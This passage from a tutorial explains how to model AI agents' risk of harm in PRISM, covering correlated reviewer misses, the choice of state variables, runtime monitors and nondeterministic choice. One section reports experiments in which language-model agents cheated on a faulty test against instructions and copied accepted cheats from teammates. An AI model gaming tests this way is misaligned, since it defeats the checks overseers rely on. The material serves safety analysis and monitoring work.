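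PRISM's built-in label `"deadlock"` still applies to these states after PRISM has added the loops. `P=? [ F "deadlock" ]` returns the 8.9%, and `E [ F "deadlock" ]` prints a path that ends in a stuck state. The switch `-nofixdl` turns the warning into an error. An expected-value query such as `R{"errors"}=? [ F s>=2 ]` can also reveal the problem, because it returns infinity if some runs never finish.

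The warning is most useful when only mistakes can trigger it, which is a good reason to write the loops for intended end states by hand, as in the refund agent's `[] s>=2 -> true;`. Junge and colleagues model programs that stop when they have finished, so their query checks for states that satisfy "deadlock" but not "end".

### Joint steps and independent failures

Joint steps treat the modules' failures as independent, which can make a second safeguard look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers look at each of the refund agent's errors:

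```
module reviewer1
  v1 : [0..2] init 0;     // 0 no verdict, 1 caught, 2 missed

  [look]  s=1 & v1=0 -> 0.8:(v1'=1) + 0.2:(v1'=2);
  [reply] v1>0 -> (v1'=0);
endmodule

module reviewer2 = reviewer1 [ v1=v2 ] endmodule
```

The agent's `reply` command leads to harm only if both reviewers miss the error. In this model they both miss 4% of errors, and the formula m/(2 + m) gives a 1.96% probability of harm.

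Two real reviewers probably find the same errors difficult, especially if both are copies of one language model. Suppose one error in five is hard to spot, and each reviewer misses 80% of the hard errors and 5% of the others. Each reviewer still misses 20% of errors overall, but 13% get past both, and the probability of harm is 6.1%. If the reviewers always miss the same errors, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the probability of harm returns to 9.1%. To represent the shared difficulty, a modeller can add a variable that the model sets at random when the error occurs, and make both reviewers' miss probabilities depend on it.

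Checking the PRISM file cannot expose a mistaken assumption that two reviewers miss errors independently, because the file contains nothing about how often both miss the same error. To test the assumption, the modeller has to show both reviewers the same known errors and compare the share that both miss with the product of their individual miss rates.

A model that repeats a draw with the same probability after each failure also treats the attempts as independent. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models an aircraft that follows a centre line using camera images and a neural network. A run-time check rejects 17.9% of the images. After a rejection, the system takes a new reading, and it aborts after a fixed number of rejections in a row. If that number is three, the modelled chance of aborting in any one round is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But three images of the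 same scene in the same light would probably all be rejected far more often than that. The study's finding that the system very rarely aborts therefore depends on the assumption of independence.

### Updates that read old values

A modeller who is used to ordinary programming may forget that updates read the old values, and shorten the deployment model like this:

```
s    : [0..1] init 0;
bug  : bool init false;
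harm : bool init false;

[] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=1)&(bug'=true)&(harm'=bug);
[] s=1 -> true;
```

The model should make a bug cause harm as soon as it goes live. But `harm'=bug` copies the old value of `bug`, which is false, so `P=? [ F harm ]` returns 0 instead of 0.1.

For a small model, the quickest check is to print all reachable states with `-exportmodel stdout.sta`. One of the three states listed here is `(1,true,false)`, in which the change is live and has a bug but harm is false. Replacing the variable with `label "harm" = s=1 & bug;` fixes this, because PRISM evaluates a label in the current state. The PRISM manual recommends formulas and labels for such derived quantities because they add no states.

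The same delay occurs between modules that run in lockstep. If a monitor updates its flag in the same step in which the agent reads it, the agent always acts on the flag's value from the previous step.

### Deadlines that count the wrong steps

A bound such as `F<=20` counts the model's transitions, whatever they stand for. In the single-module refund agent, one transition is one round of work, and the probability of harm within 20 steps is 8.0%. Suppose the modeller divides every round into five phases, with the real change in the last one:

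```
pc : [0..4] init 0;

[]    pc<4 -> (pc'=pc+1);
[act] pc=4 & s=0 -> 0.85:(s'=0)&(pc'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1)&(pc'=0)
                  + 0.10:(s'=2)&(pc'=0);
```

The other states get similar `act` commands. Twenty steps now cover only four rounds, and `P=? [ F<=20 "harm" ]` returns 2.6%. A specification that allows at most 5% within 20 rounds would appear to hold. Without a deadline, both versions give 1/11, so comparing the unbounded results does not reveal the mistake.

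A reward can count the rounds directly:

```
rewards "rounds"
  [act] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The query `R{"rounds"}=? [ C<=20 ]` gives the expected number of rounds completed in 20 steps, which is 4. Raising the bound to 100 gives 8.0% again.

Multiplying the bound works only if all rounds have the same length. In the earlier model with sensing, deciding and acting, a round takes three steps, or five if it includes a review, so the modeller needs a separate variable to count rounds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* uses a program counter for the stages within a round and a second counter that runs up to a horizon N. The queries then need no deadline, but the model is larger because the round number becomes part of the state.

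When modules take turns, a step bound counts the steps of all of them together. If two refund agents take turns in a Markov chain, a bound of 20 steps gives each agent ten on average. In an MDP, a policy can give all 20 steps to one agent.

### A routine of sanity checks

These checks take a few minutes on a small model and are worth repeating after every change.

1. **Confirm that each label can be reached.** This means one `E [ F ... ]` query for each label, including the good outcomes. If every run is supposed to finish, `P>=1 [ F s>=2 ]` or its equivalent should be true.

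2. **Read the warnings in the log.** Every deadlock needs an explanation. Running the model with `-nofixdl` makes sure that nobody overlooks one.

3. **Compare the number of states with a hand count.** The deployment model should have seven: one for writing, two each for written and tested (with and without a bug), one for live and one for harm. PRISM reports six, because harm is missing. For a large model, the modeller can first reduce the ranges of the variables and the number of modules until a hand count is possible.

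4. **Simulate some runs and read them.** The command `prism deploy.prism -simpath '10,probs=true' stdout` prints one random run, with the action, its probability and all variables at each step. By default the simulator stops when it detects a deterministic loop, so the last line shows whether the run ended where it should. Random runs seldom include rare events, but in PRISM's graphical interface the modeller can select each transition by hand and steer the run into an error.

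5. **Plant a known fault and predict the result.** If the refund agent's reviewer misses everything (m = 1), the probability of harm should be one third. If every change in the deployment model contains a bug, harm should be certain, but the faulty version still returns 0. It is important to write down the expected number first. In the model with the withdrawal command, setting m to 1 raises the probability of harm from 0.44% to 2.2%. That looks like a reasonable response until one compares it with the 33% that a useless reviewer should produce when customers rarely withdraw.

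PRISM can store such predictions next to the query, in comments that its test mode reads:

```
// RESULT (m=0): 0.0
// RESULT (m=1): 0.3333333
P=? [ F "harm" ];
```

If `m` has no value in the model file, the command `prism refund.prism refund.props -const m=0:1 -test` checks both cases and reports an error if either result has changed.

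## Choosing state variables so that the Markov property holds

The sanity checks test whether a PRISM file matches what the modeller meant to write. A file can pass all of them and still give the wrong probability of harm because it omits a variable that affects the real system's next step. The Markov property then fails for the chosen states.

Write S[t] for the state at step t and A[t] for the action taken there. The Markov property is the condition that

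```
P( S[t+1] = s' | S[t] = s, A[t] = a, all earlier states and actions )
  = P( S[t+1] = s' | S[t] = s, A[t] = a )
```

for every next state s' and every history that can lead to s. In a Markov chain the action drops out. PRISM also needs these probabilities to be the same at every step t, so an agent that becomes less careful over time needs a variable for that.

Whether the Markov property holds depends on the choice of variables as much as on the system. In principle, a modeller can always satisfy it by making the whole history the state, but then no state would occur twice in a run, the number of states would grow without limit, and the logs would contain too few repetitions to estimate transition probabilities. The aim is a short summary of the past that predicts the next step as well as the full history does.

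### Three looks at the same error

Suppose the refund agent's reviewer looks at each error three times, and harm occurs only if the reviewer misses it all three times. In a test, the reviewer missed 20% of errors at the first look. If the second and third looks each also miss 20% of the errors that reach them, the probability of missing an error all three times is 0.2³ = 0.008. Under that assumption, the formula m/(2 + m) gives a probability of harm of 0.4%, and `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` is true.

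This treats the attempts as independent, like the model of the aircraft that takes a new reading after each rejected image. Suppose instead that one error in five is a kind the reviewer never recognises, such as a forged receipt that looks genuine, and that the reviewer catches all the others immediately. The test results would be the same, with 20% of errors missed at the first look, but every error missed then would also be missed at the other two looks. The true value of m would be 0.2, and the probability of harm would be 9.1%, as if the reviewer had looked only once.

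Logging every look does not help if the modeller pools the results. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors on the first look and misses the other 20 on all three looks. That makes 60 misses in 140 looks, a rate of 3/7. Cubing this rate gives a probability of 0.079 for three misses in a row, and the probability of harm comes out as 3.8%. More logs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. *ProbGuard* notes the same limit on its statistical guarantee, which covers error from having too few traces but not from a poor choice of states.

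The missing variable is the number of times the reviewer has already missed the current error:

```
dtmc

const double m0 = 0.2;  // miss probability at the first look
const double m1 = 1;    // after one miss
const double m2 = 1;    // after two misses

module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 unnoticed error, 2 done, 3 harm
  n : [0..2] init 0;    // misses so far on the current error

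  [] s=0       -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 & n=0 -> 1-m0:(s'=0) + m0:(n'=1);
  [] s=1 & n=1 -> 1-m1:(s'=0)&(n'=0) + m1:(n'=2);
  [] s=1 & n=2 -> 1-m2:(s'=0)&(n'=0) + m2:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2      -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

This model has six reachable states and returns 9.1%. The modeller has to estimate a separate miss probability for each value of n, because with all three constants at 0.2 the result is 0.4% again, even with the counter.

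A variable for the kind of error would give the same result, but the logs do not record which errors the reviewer is unable to recognise. They do record misses, and since an unnoticed error has been missed at every look so far, the number of misses, n, fully describes the history of looks at it.

Real reviewers probably fall between these two extremes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability of getting past a look. Errors that survive several looks are mostly the ones with a high probability, so each further look achieves less. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the chance of a miss after j earlier misses is

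```
( p (1 − ρ) + j ρ ) / ( 1 − ρ + j ρ )
```

where p is the miss rate at the first look and ρ is the correlation between two looks at the same error. The table applies this to the refund agent.

| Assumption | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | All three miss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent looks (ρ = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.050 | 2.4% |
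| Pooled rate | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.079 | 3.8% |
| Same errors always missed (ρ = 1) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 9.1% |

A correlation of 0.11 is enough to break the 1% bound. The gap also widens with the number of checks. In one of Han's examples, assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten.

The earlier test with known errors also gives ρ. If the same reviewer looks at each error twice and misses a fraction q of them both times, then ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Without the beta assumption, a model with three looks requires the reviewer to look at each test error three times. Han also argues that the test has to use the agent's own errors, because a reviewer can be good at finding errors in general and still share the agent's blind spots.

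A second review may find more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by a language model. Two separate reviews by that same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. Still, a Markov model of such a pipeline should probably include in its state which reviewer has already checked the work.

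A modeller who cannot measure the correlation can assume the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper limits on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the individual checks are correlated. The last row of the table gives the worst case for the three looks.

### Working outwards from the specification

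The modeller can start with every quantity that the specification mentions, since the checker cannot evaluate the specification without them. The modeller then adds whatever changes the probability of each quantity's next value, and repeats this step for the additions. In the refund example, harm depends on whether a look misses the error, and that depends on earlier misses. The modeller can stop when recording more of the past no longer improves the prediction of the next step. Any other variable can be left out if it does not affect these probabilities. For example, the model can omit the customer's language if errors and misses are equally common in every language, even though language greatly affects the agent's work.

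*ProbGuard* automates the first step by taking its yes-or-no variables directly from the specification. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The variables are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

The first step alone is not enough here, because a robot that left one minute ago and a robot that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, since the limit has not passed for either. Suppose a robot outside the kitchen returns each minute with probability 0.2. A robot that has just left will break the rule with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, while one that left nine minutes ago will break it with probability 80%. A chain learned from traces with the three yes-or-no variables gives 11% in both cases, so a monitor using it would warn too late. Replacing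 the third variable with the number of minutes since the robot left solves this problem.

### Deadlines and budgets

Deadlines that can start more than once in a run need a similar counter. A bound such as `F<=100` counts from the start of the run, but a traffic rule may require a car to move off within 100 steps of every green light. For such rules, *ProbGuard* adds a monitor that starts a countdown when the light turns green with the road clear, and resets when the car moves. In PRISM it could look like this, where `go` and `moving` are formulas over the other modules' variables:

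```
const int K = 100;

module deadline
  c : [-1..K+1] init K+1;  // K+1 idle, K to 0 counting down, -1 too late

  [step] c=K+1 & go & !moving    -> (c'=K);
  [step] c=K+1 & !(go & !moving) -> true;
  [step] c>=0 & c<=K & moving    -> (c'=K+1);
  [step] c>=0 & c<=K & !moving   -> (c'=c-1);
  [step] c=-1                    -> true;
endmodule
```

Checking the rule is now a plain reachability question of whether c ever becomes −1. One countdown is enough even if the condition recurs while it is running, because a response that meets the first deadline also meets the later ones.

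A deadline of K steps adds a monitor with K + 3 states, which is 103 for K = 100. The monitor can multiply the model's size by up to that number, so a chain with 8 states could grow to 824. In *ProbGuard*'s definition, which the code follows, the countdown still accepts a response one step late. Starting it at K − 1 makes the deadline exact and saves a state. One extra step is trivial for a limit of 100 steps, but it matters for the limit of two in another rule that *ProbGuard* checks.

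The state also needs to record how much of any budget is left. Many agents have a limit on steps, tool calls or money, and the amount left determines when the run has to end and may change how the agent behaves. Suppose the original refund agent, whose reviewer looks once, has 20 steps. If its behaviour never changes, the probability of harm within those steps is 8.0%. If it hurries in the last five steps, and its chance of an error while working rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the probability is 9.6%. A model without a variable for the remaining steps cannot represent this change in behaviour.

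### What other agents have done

When agents share their work, one agent's behaviour can depend on what it has seen the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, from 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way the instructions prohibited.

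When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A model of such a network therefore needs a variable for cheating nearby:

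```
formula cheat = (cheater_nearby ? 0.44 : 0.02);
```

If the state doesn't record whether earlier agents cheated, the model greatly underestimates the chance that several agents cheat together. Suppose the first of two agents cheats with probability 0.02, and the second, which sees the first one's work, cheats with probability 0.44 if the first did. The probability that both cheat is then 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.9%. The second agent cheats 2.8% of the time on average, and a model that uses this average regardless of what the first agent did puts the probability that both cheat at 0.02 × 0.028, or about 0.06%, which is about fifteen times too low.

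Vaid's other experiments help to decide how much detail the variable needs:

- Most of the effect comes from the first cheat. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. A yes-or-no variable would lose little compared with a count.
- The label matters. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The model should distinguish accepted cheats from rejected ones.
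- Warnings matter too. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.
- The effect can outlast the task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The variable should therefore keep its value until the agent's context is cleared.

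Some agents do not need any of this, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The figures also may not apply to other work, since all the tasks were programming problems, and on the second problem in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### Testing whether the history still matters

Traces can show whether the chosen variables are sufficient. However, if a modeller estimates a Markov chain by counting the transitions in complete runs, comparing the chain's probability of harm with the share of those runs that ended in harm is useless as a test. The two are always equal, even if the Markov property fails badly, because the chain and the traces have the same average number of visits to each state and the same share of those visits leading directly to harm.

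If the model of the reviewer with the blind spot has a single state for an unnoticed error, 80 of the 140 looks lead back to work, 40 lead to another look and 20 lead to harm. A chain with the corresponding probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 correctly gives 9.1%. The earlier figure of 3.8% was wrong because it came from cubing a pooled rate instead of counting the transitions into harm. However, the chain assigns a 27% risk of harm to every unnoticed error, even one that the reviewer has already missed twice, for which the true risk is 100%. The chain also cannot predict what a fourth look would achieve.

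A better test compares what happens after different histories. Here the reviewer misses 20% of errors at the first look and 100% at later looks, so the previous step clearly matters. With real data, the modeller has to decide whether such a difference is more than chance. TraceToChain, the tool presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for every extra probability it has to estimate. The tool compares a first-order chain, which uses only the current state, with a second-order chain, which also uses the state before it:

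```
Δ = −2 (ℓ2 − ℓ1) + 2 (k2 − k1)
```

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the traces under a chain, and k is the chain's number of free probabilities. The first-order chain is acceptable if Δ is positive. For the 140 looks, the first-order model has a single miss rate of 3/7, and ℓ1 is −95.6. The second-order model has separate miss rates for first and later looks, and ℓ2 is −50.0. With one extra free probability, Δ is −89, so the first-order chain is clearly rejected. With only ten errors in the same proportions, Δ would still be −7.

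Another test is to multiply the table of one-step probabilities by itself and compare the result with the two-step probabilities seen in the traces. The two should match if the Markov property holds. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses this test, along with a relative of the AIC, to check a Markov model of how language models move between phases of reasoning. In the refund example, the single-state chain predicts that an unnoticed error will have led to harm two steps later with probability 9/49, or 18%, but the share in the traces is 40 out of 140, or 29%.

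Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A first-order chain with five ordinary states and two end states has 30 free probabilities, and a second-order chain has up to 150, so when there are few traces the penalty can hide a real dependence. The tests also can't detect the influence of anything the logs leave out. If the reviewer in the example had looked at each error only once, no analysis of those logs could have revealed the blind spot.

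Dependence can also reach back further than two steps. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded whether language models refused, flattered the user or gave false answers at each turn of a conversation. On one set of unsafe requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. Across the behaviours studied, the last turn had by far the largest effect, but the second and third most recent turns still improved predictions of the model's next behaviour. Earlier turns had less influence when the conversation jumped between unrelated topics. For an agent built on a language model, recent behaviour is therefore a good candidate for a state variable, perhaps together with whether the topic has changed.

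### Finding states automatically

Choosing variables by hand takes time, and the choice has to be revised whenever the agent changes. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that still relies on states chosen by hand. The tool learns an MDP from the agent's actions during operation and repeatedly checks it with Storm, but the developer has to list the states in a configuration file. For a program-repair agent, the states are stages such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. With these states, the model can't distinguish an agent that has already failed nine times to fix a bug from one making its first attempt.

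TraceToChain builds the states itself. It describes each step in a trace by features such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry. It then groups similar steps into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best, and each cluster becomes a state. After estimating the transition probabilities from smoothed counts, it runs the AIC test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

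```
D = max over t of | F_chain(t) − F_traces(t) |
```

F(t) is the share of successful runs that have succeeded by step t. The tool accepts the chain only if Δ is positive and the p-value for D is above 0.05. This p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if the chain is right.

Both tests are necessary. On 15 sets of artificial traces from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none, while the AIC test rejected all 15. On 30 sets from a true first-order chain, the combined rule accepted all 30. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also tested the whole procedure on artificial traces in the style of seven agent frameworks, using 200 traces for fitting and 200 for testing for each framework. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step differed from the observed share by at most 0.053.

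A Markov chain generated the seven sets of traces, so these results show that the tool can recover a Markov chain, but not that real agents behave like one. The tool has not been tested on raw traces from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, or τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, because both would first need a stable set of features for each step. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only successful runs, so it does not measure when failures happen, which matters for safety work.

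Clustering also groups steps with similar features, even though their futures may differ. The reviewer's three looks would probably end up in one cluster unless the features included the retry flag, which would separate the first look from the later two.

TriCEGAR, AgentGuard's successor, groups situations by what the agent does next. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, record a snapshot of the agent's variables before each tool call and build a decision tree from the snapshots. Each branch point is a yes-or-no question (a predicate), such as whether the tests have passed or whether the agent has written more than a certain number of files. Each leaf of the tree is a state of the MDP. At every branch, the algorithm picks the question with the highest information gain about the next tool call:

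```
gain = H(B) − ( |B_yes|/|B| · H(B_yes) + |B_no|/|B| · H(B_no) )
```

B is the set of snapshots at that point in the tree, and the question splits it into B_yes and B_no. H is the entropy of the next tool call, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 if the call is always the same and 1 if two calls are equally likely. The tree stops growing when no question has a gain above a set minimum.

The next tool call is easy to record, but it can be a poor guide to risk. Before each of the reviewer's three looks, the next call is the same request for a review, so its entropy is 0 and the tree merges the three looks into one state. If the target were instead whether the current error ends in harm, asking whether the reviewer has already missed it would reduce the entropy by 0.47 bits out of 0.99. TriCEGAR's general definition allows this target, although the prototype uses the next tool call. The algorithm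 also uses each variable at most once on any path through the tree, so it can distinguish no misses from some misses, but not one from two.

Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They built a model from 1,000 normal traces and used it to flag unusual runs among 1,000 traces with planted anomalies. The model detected runs with an abnormal length or an abnormal ratio of reads to writes, but the ratio check also produced many false alarms. The researchers suspect some states combine situations that should be separate. TriCEGAR is supposed to correct this by splitting states whenever the checker finds a path to failure that the traces do not support, but they had not yet built this refinement loop.

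## Deciding between a probability and a nondeterministic choice

After choosing the state variables, the modeller has to describe how their values change. Often nobody knows which value comes next. The modeller can assign a probability to each possibility or, in an MDP, leave the choice nondeterministic. The better option depends on why the next value is unknown.

### Chance, decisions and ignorance

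*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses probabilities for uncertainty in the environment, such as noisy sensors and faulty hardware, and nondeterminism for decisions. The PRISM manual also recommends an MDP when the environment or the scheduler is unknown. Unmeasured frequencies need separate treatment.

| What is unknown | Example | How to model it |
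|---|---|---|
| The next outcome of a process with a stable frequency | Whether a reviewer with a measured miss rate of 20% misses this error | A probability |
| A decision that someone will make | Which task a user sends, or which reviewer the agent picks | A nondeterministic choice |
| The frequency itself | The miss rate of a reviewer whom nobody has tested | A constant without a value, checked over a range |

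To tell chance from a decision, the modeller can ask whether an event's frequency would stay the same if somebody gained from changing it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the presence of humans among the things to model with probabilities. That is reasonable for pedestrians who happen to cross a robot's path, but not for a person who is trying to make the robot fail.

An unknown frequency is still a single number. The modeller can leave it undefined and run an experiment over its possible values, as with the miss probability m earlier. Parametric model checking returns a formula instead, which for the refund agent would be m/(2 + m). If some data are available, the model can use a range of probabilities estimated from them.

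Replacing an unknown frequency with a nondeterministic choice is safe, but it can exaggerate the risk. Suppose a router sends each request to one of two copies of a database, and nobody knows how often it picks the first. A refund goes wrong if the agent checks the balance in one copy and records the payment in the other. If the router picks the first copy with a fixed probability f, independently each time, the two requests go to different copies with probability 2f(1 − f), which is at most 50%. If both picks are nondeterministic, the maximum probability is 100%, because a policy can pick the first copy for the check and the second for the payment. Parameter lifting, a technique that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, deliberately replaces each unknown probability with a nondeterministic choice between its extreme values, so its bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary.

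### Routine and novel tasks

Suppose the refund agent now works in sessions. On each step of work a user sends it a task, which is either routine, with a 0.01 probability of an error, or novel, with a probability of 0.05. The session still ends with probability 0.10 per step, and the reviewer still misses 20% of errors. If the model leaves the kind of task open, it looks like this:

```
mdp

const double m = 0.2;

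module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 unnoticed error, 2 done, 3 harm

  [routine] s=0  -> 0.89:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  [novel]   s=0  -> 0.85:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
  []        s=1  -> 1-m:(s'=0) + m:(s'=3);
  []        s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

`Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 2.0%, the risk if all tasks are routine, and `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 9.1%, the risk if all are novel. Every mix of the two kinds, in any order, gives a risk in this range.

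To get a single number, the modeller has to assume a mix. If each task is novel with probability q, the average probability of an error is 0.01 + 0.04q, and a Markov chain needs only one command for both kinds:

```
const double q = 0.5;               // share of novel tasks
const double p = 0.01 + 0.04*q;     // average probability of an error

[] s=0 -> 0.9-p:(s'=0) + p:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=2);
```

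With an even mix, the probability of harm is 5.7%, so the specification `P<0.06 [ F "harm" ]` is true. It becomes false once more than 55% of tasks are novel, which could happen if the company launches a new product and customers start asking about it. An attacker who notices that the agent struggles with novel tasks can send only those and raise the probability of harm to 9.1%. On the MDP, the same specification is false from the start, while `P<0.10 [ F "harm" ]` is true however the mix shifts.

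A modeller can also introduce the even mix by accident. If the first line is `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, PRISM chooses between the commands with overlapping guards with equal probability and returns 5.7%, although nobody has decided that half the tasks are novel.

Even when the mix of tasks is correct, the result depends on whether the kind of task is drawn once per session or separately for each task. If a user sends only one kind of task per session, and half of the sessions contain novel tasks, the risk is the average of 2.0% and 9.1%, which is 5.5%. A Markov chain for this case needs a variable that stores the kind of task for the whole session. The MDP gives the same range of risks whether the kind is drawn per session or per task.

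An assumed mix is still useful for some questions. A company forecasting its losses from an agent with steady traffic needs the average, and the maximum would mislead it. The maximum is the relevant number for a safety requirement that must hold whoever uses the agent.

### Agents with known and unknown policies

The agent's own behaviour can be treated in the same way. A fixed, known policy turns an MDP of the environment into a Markov chain, called the induced chain. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculate its transition probabilities as

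```
P(s, s') = sum over actions a of  π(a | s) · P(s, a, s')
```

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For example, if the refund agent sends 30% of its errors to the reviewer who misses 20% and the rest to the one who misses 10%, the combined miss probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13. With the original error rate of 0.05, the probability of harm is 6.1%.

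Gross and Spieker applied the method to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple games. Their program builds the chain by the same outward search as the tool for LLM policies described earlier, but follows every action the network might take instead of a single one. In a simplified version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the trained policy succeeds with probability 0.70. The maximum over all policies in the MDP is 1.0, so a better policy could always cross. In a game where the player avoids two moving obstacles, the trained policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84, while the worst possible policy is certain to collide.

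The chain has to include the policy's randomness. An older shortcut kept only the most probable action in each state. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, this gave a collision probability of 0. When Gross and Spieker included every action the policy might take, the probability was 1. The game has no time limit in this test, so even rare mistakes probably make an eventual collision certain. A modeller who replaces a language model's sampled outputs with its most likely output could make the same error.

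The method requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. It can be slow, because the program has to run the network in every reachable state. For the obstacle game, building and checking the model took 1,325 seconds with the policy and 2 seconds without it. The result applies only to the version of the agent that was checked, so a developer who retrains the agent has to build a new chain.

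If the policy is unknown, for instance because the agent isn't finished or an attacker might take control of it, the modeller should leave the agent's actions open and check an MDP. The maximum probability of harm is then the worst case over every way the agent could behave with the actions it has. The minimum is the risk even the most careful agent cannot avoid. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, calculate this minimum for individual states and call it the state's danger. A large gap between the minimum and the risk under the actual policy suggests a better agent would help, while a high minimum means the environment has to change.

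### A drone with a fixed controller and with free choices

A series of drone models from the University of Glasgow shows what changes when a modeller replaces a fixed policy with open choices. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) models a drone that searches a grid for objects and carries them to a depot. In the first model, the drone follows a fixed controller: it sweeps a 7 by 4 grid row by row and returns to base to recharge when its battery falls below a threshold. The model is still an MDP because it leaves open how long each action takes.

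The second model lets the drone recharge at any time, and PRISM searches for the policy with the shortest expected mission. Under the best policies, the drone recharges when it happens to be near its base instead of waiting for the battery to run low. These policies shortened the expected mission by 39% to 60% in six test layouts. In one layout, the expected mission time fell from 285.8 to 138.0 time units, and the probability of success rose from 0.949 to 0.975. Later models also treat the search path, the power mode of the sensors and the movements of a second drone as nondeterministic choices. These added choices make the models larger and slower to check. With two drones that can also wait at base, a grid of only 5 by 4 cells has 691 million states, and the check took about four hours.

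When Giaquinta and colleagues made the controller's choices nondeterministic, they removed the nondeterminism from the action times. An MDP has only one kind of nondeterministic choice, and a single policy makes all of them. If the times had stayed nondeterministic, a search for the shortest mission would have picked the action times that shortened it most, as well as the best moves.

The refund agent has the same problem if users choose the tasks and the agent chooses the reviewer:

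| Probability of harm | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks routine | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| All tasks novel | 4.8% | 9.1% |

An MDP that leaves both the users' and the agent's choices open gives a minimum probability of 1.0%, where both act to lower it, and a maximum of 9.1%, where both act to raise it. A careful agent can keep the probability to 4.8% against hostile users, but neither extreme shows this. One way to get this number is to fix the agent's policy, leave the users' choices open and compute the maximum.

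If the best policy for the agent is not obvious, the modeller needs a stochastic game, which assigns each choice to a player. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can compute `<<agent>> Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]`, the lowest probability of harm that the agent can guarantee whatever the users do. Giaquinta and colleagues considered games for the drone, but the tools could not handle models of that size.

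### When the range is too wide

The most common objection to open choices is that the resulting range can be too wide to use. If the limit is 5%, a company can't tell from a range of 1.0% to 9.1% whether an agent is good enough.

The range can still show which unknown matters most. For the refund agent, it narrows to 1.0–4.8% if the company always uses the careful reviewer, and to 1.0–2.0% if the company accepts only routine tasks. Filtering the tasks would therefore lower the maximum more than improving the reviews.

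The modeller can also add facts that limit the choices without assigning probabilities to them. Suppose the system accepts at most three novel tasks per session. In the MDP with one reviewer, a counter enforces this:

```
n : [0..3] init 3;     // novel tasks still allowed

[novel] s=0 & n>0 -> 0.85:(n'=n-1) + 0.05:(s'=1)&(n'=n-1)
                   + 0.10:(s'=2)&(n'=n-1);
```

The maximum falls from 9.1% to 4.1%, and the lower figure holds even if an attacker uses all three novel tasks at the worst possible time. The company can enforce a limit on novel tasks, unlike an assumed mix.

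### Policies that see too much

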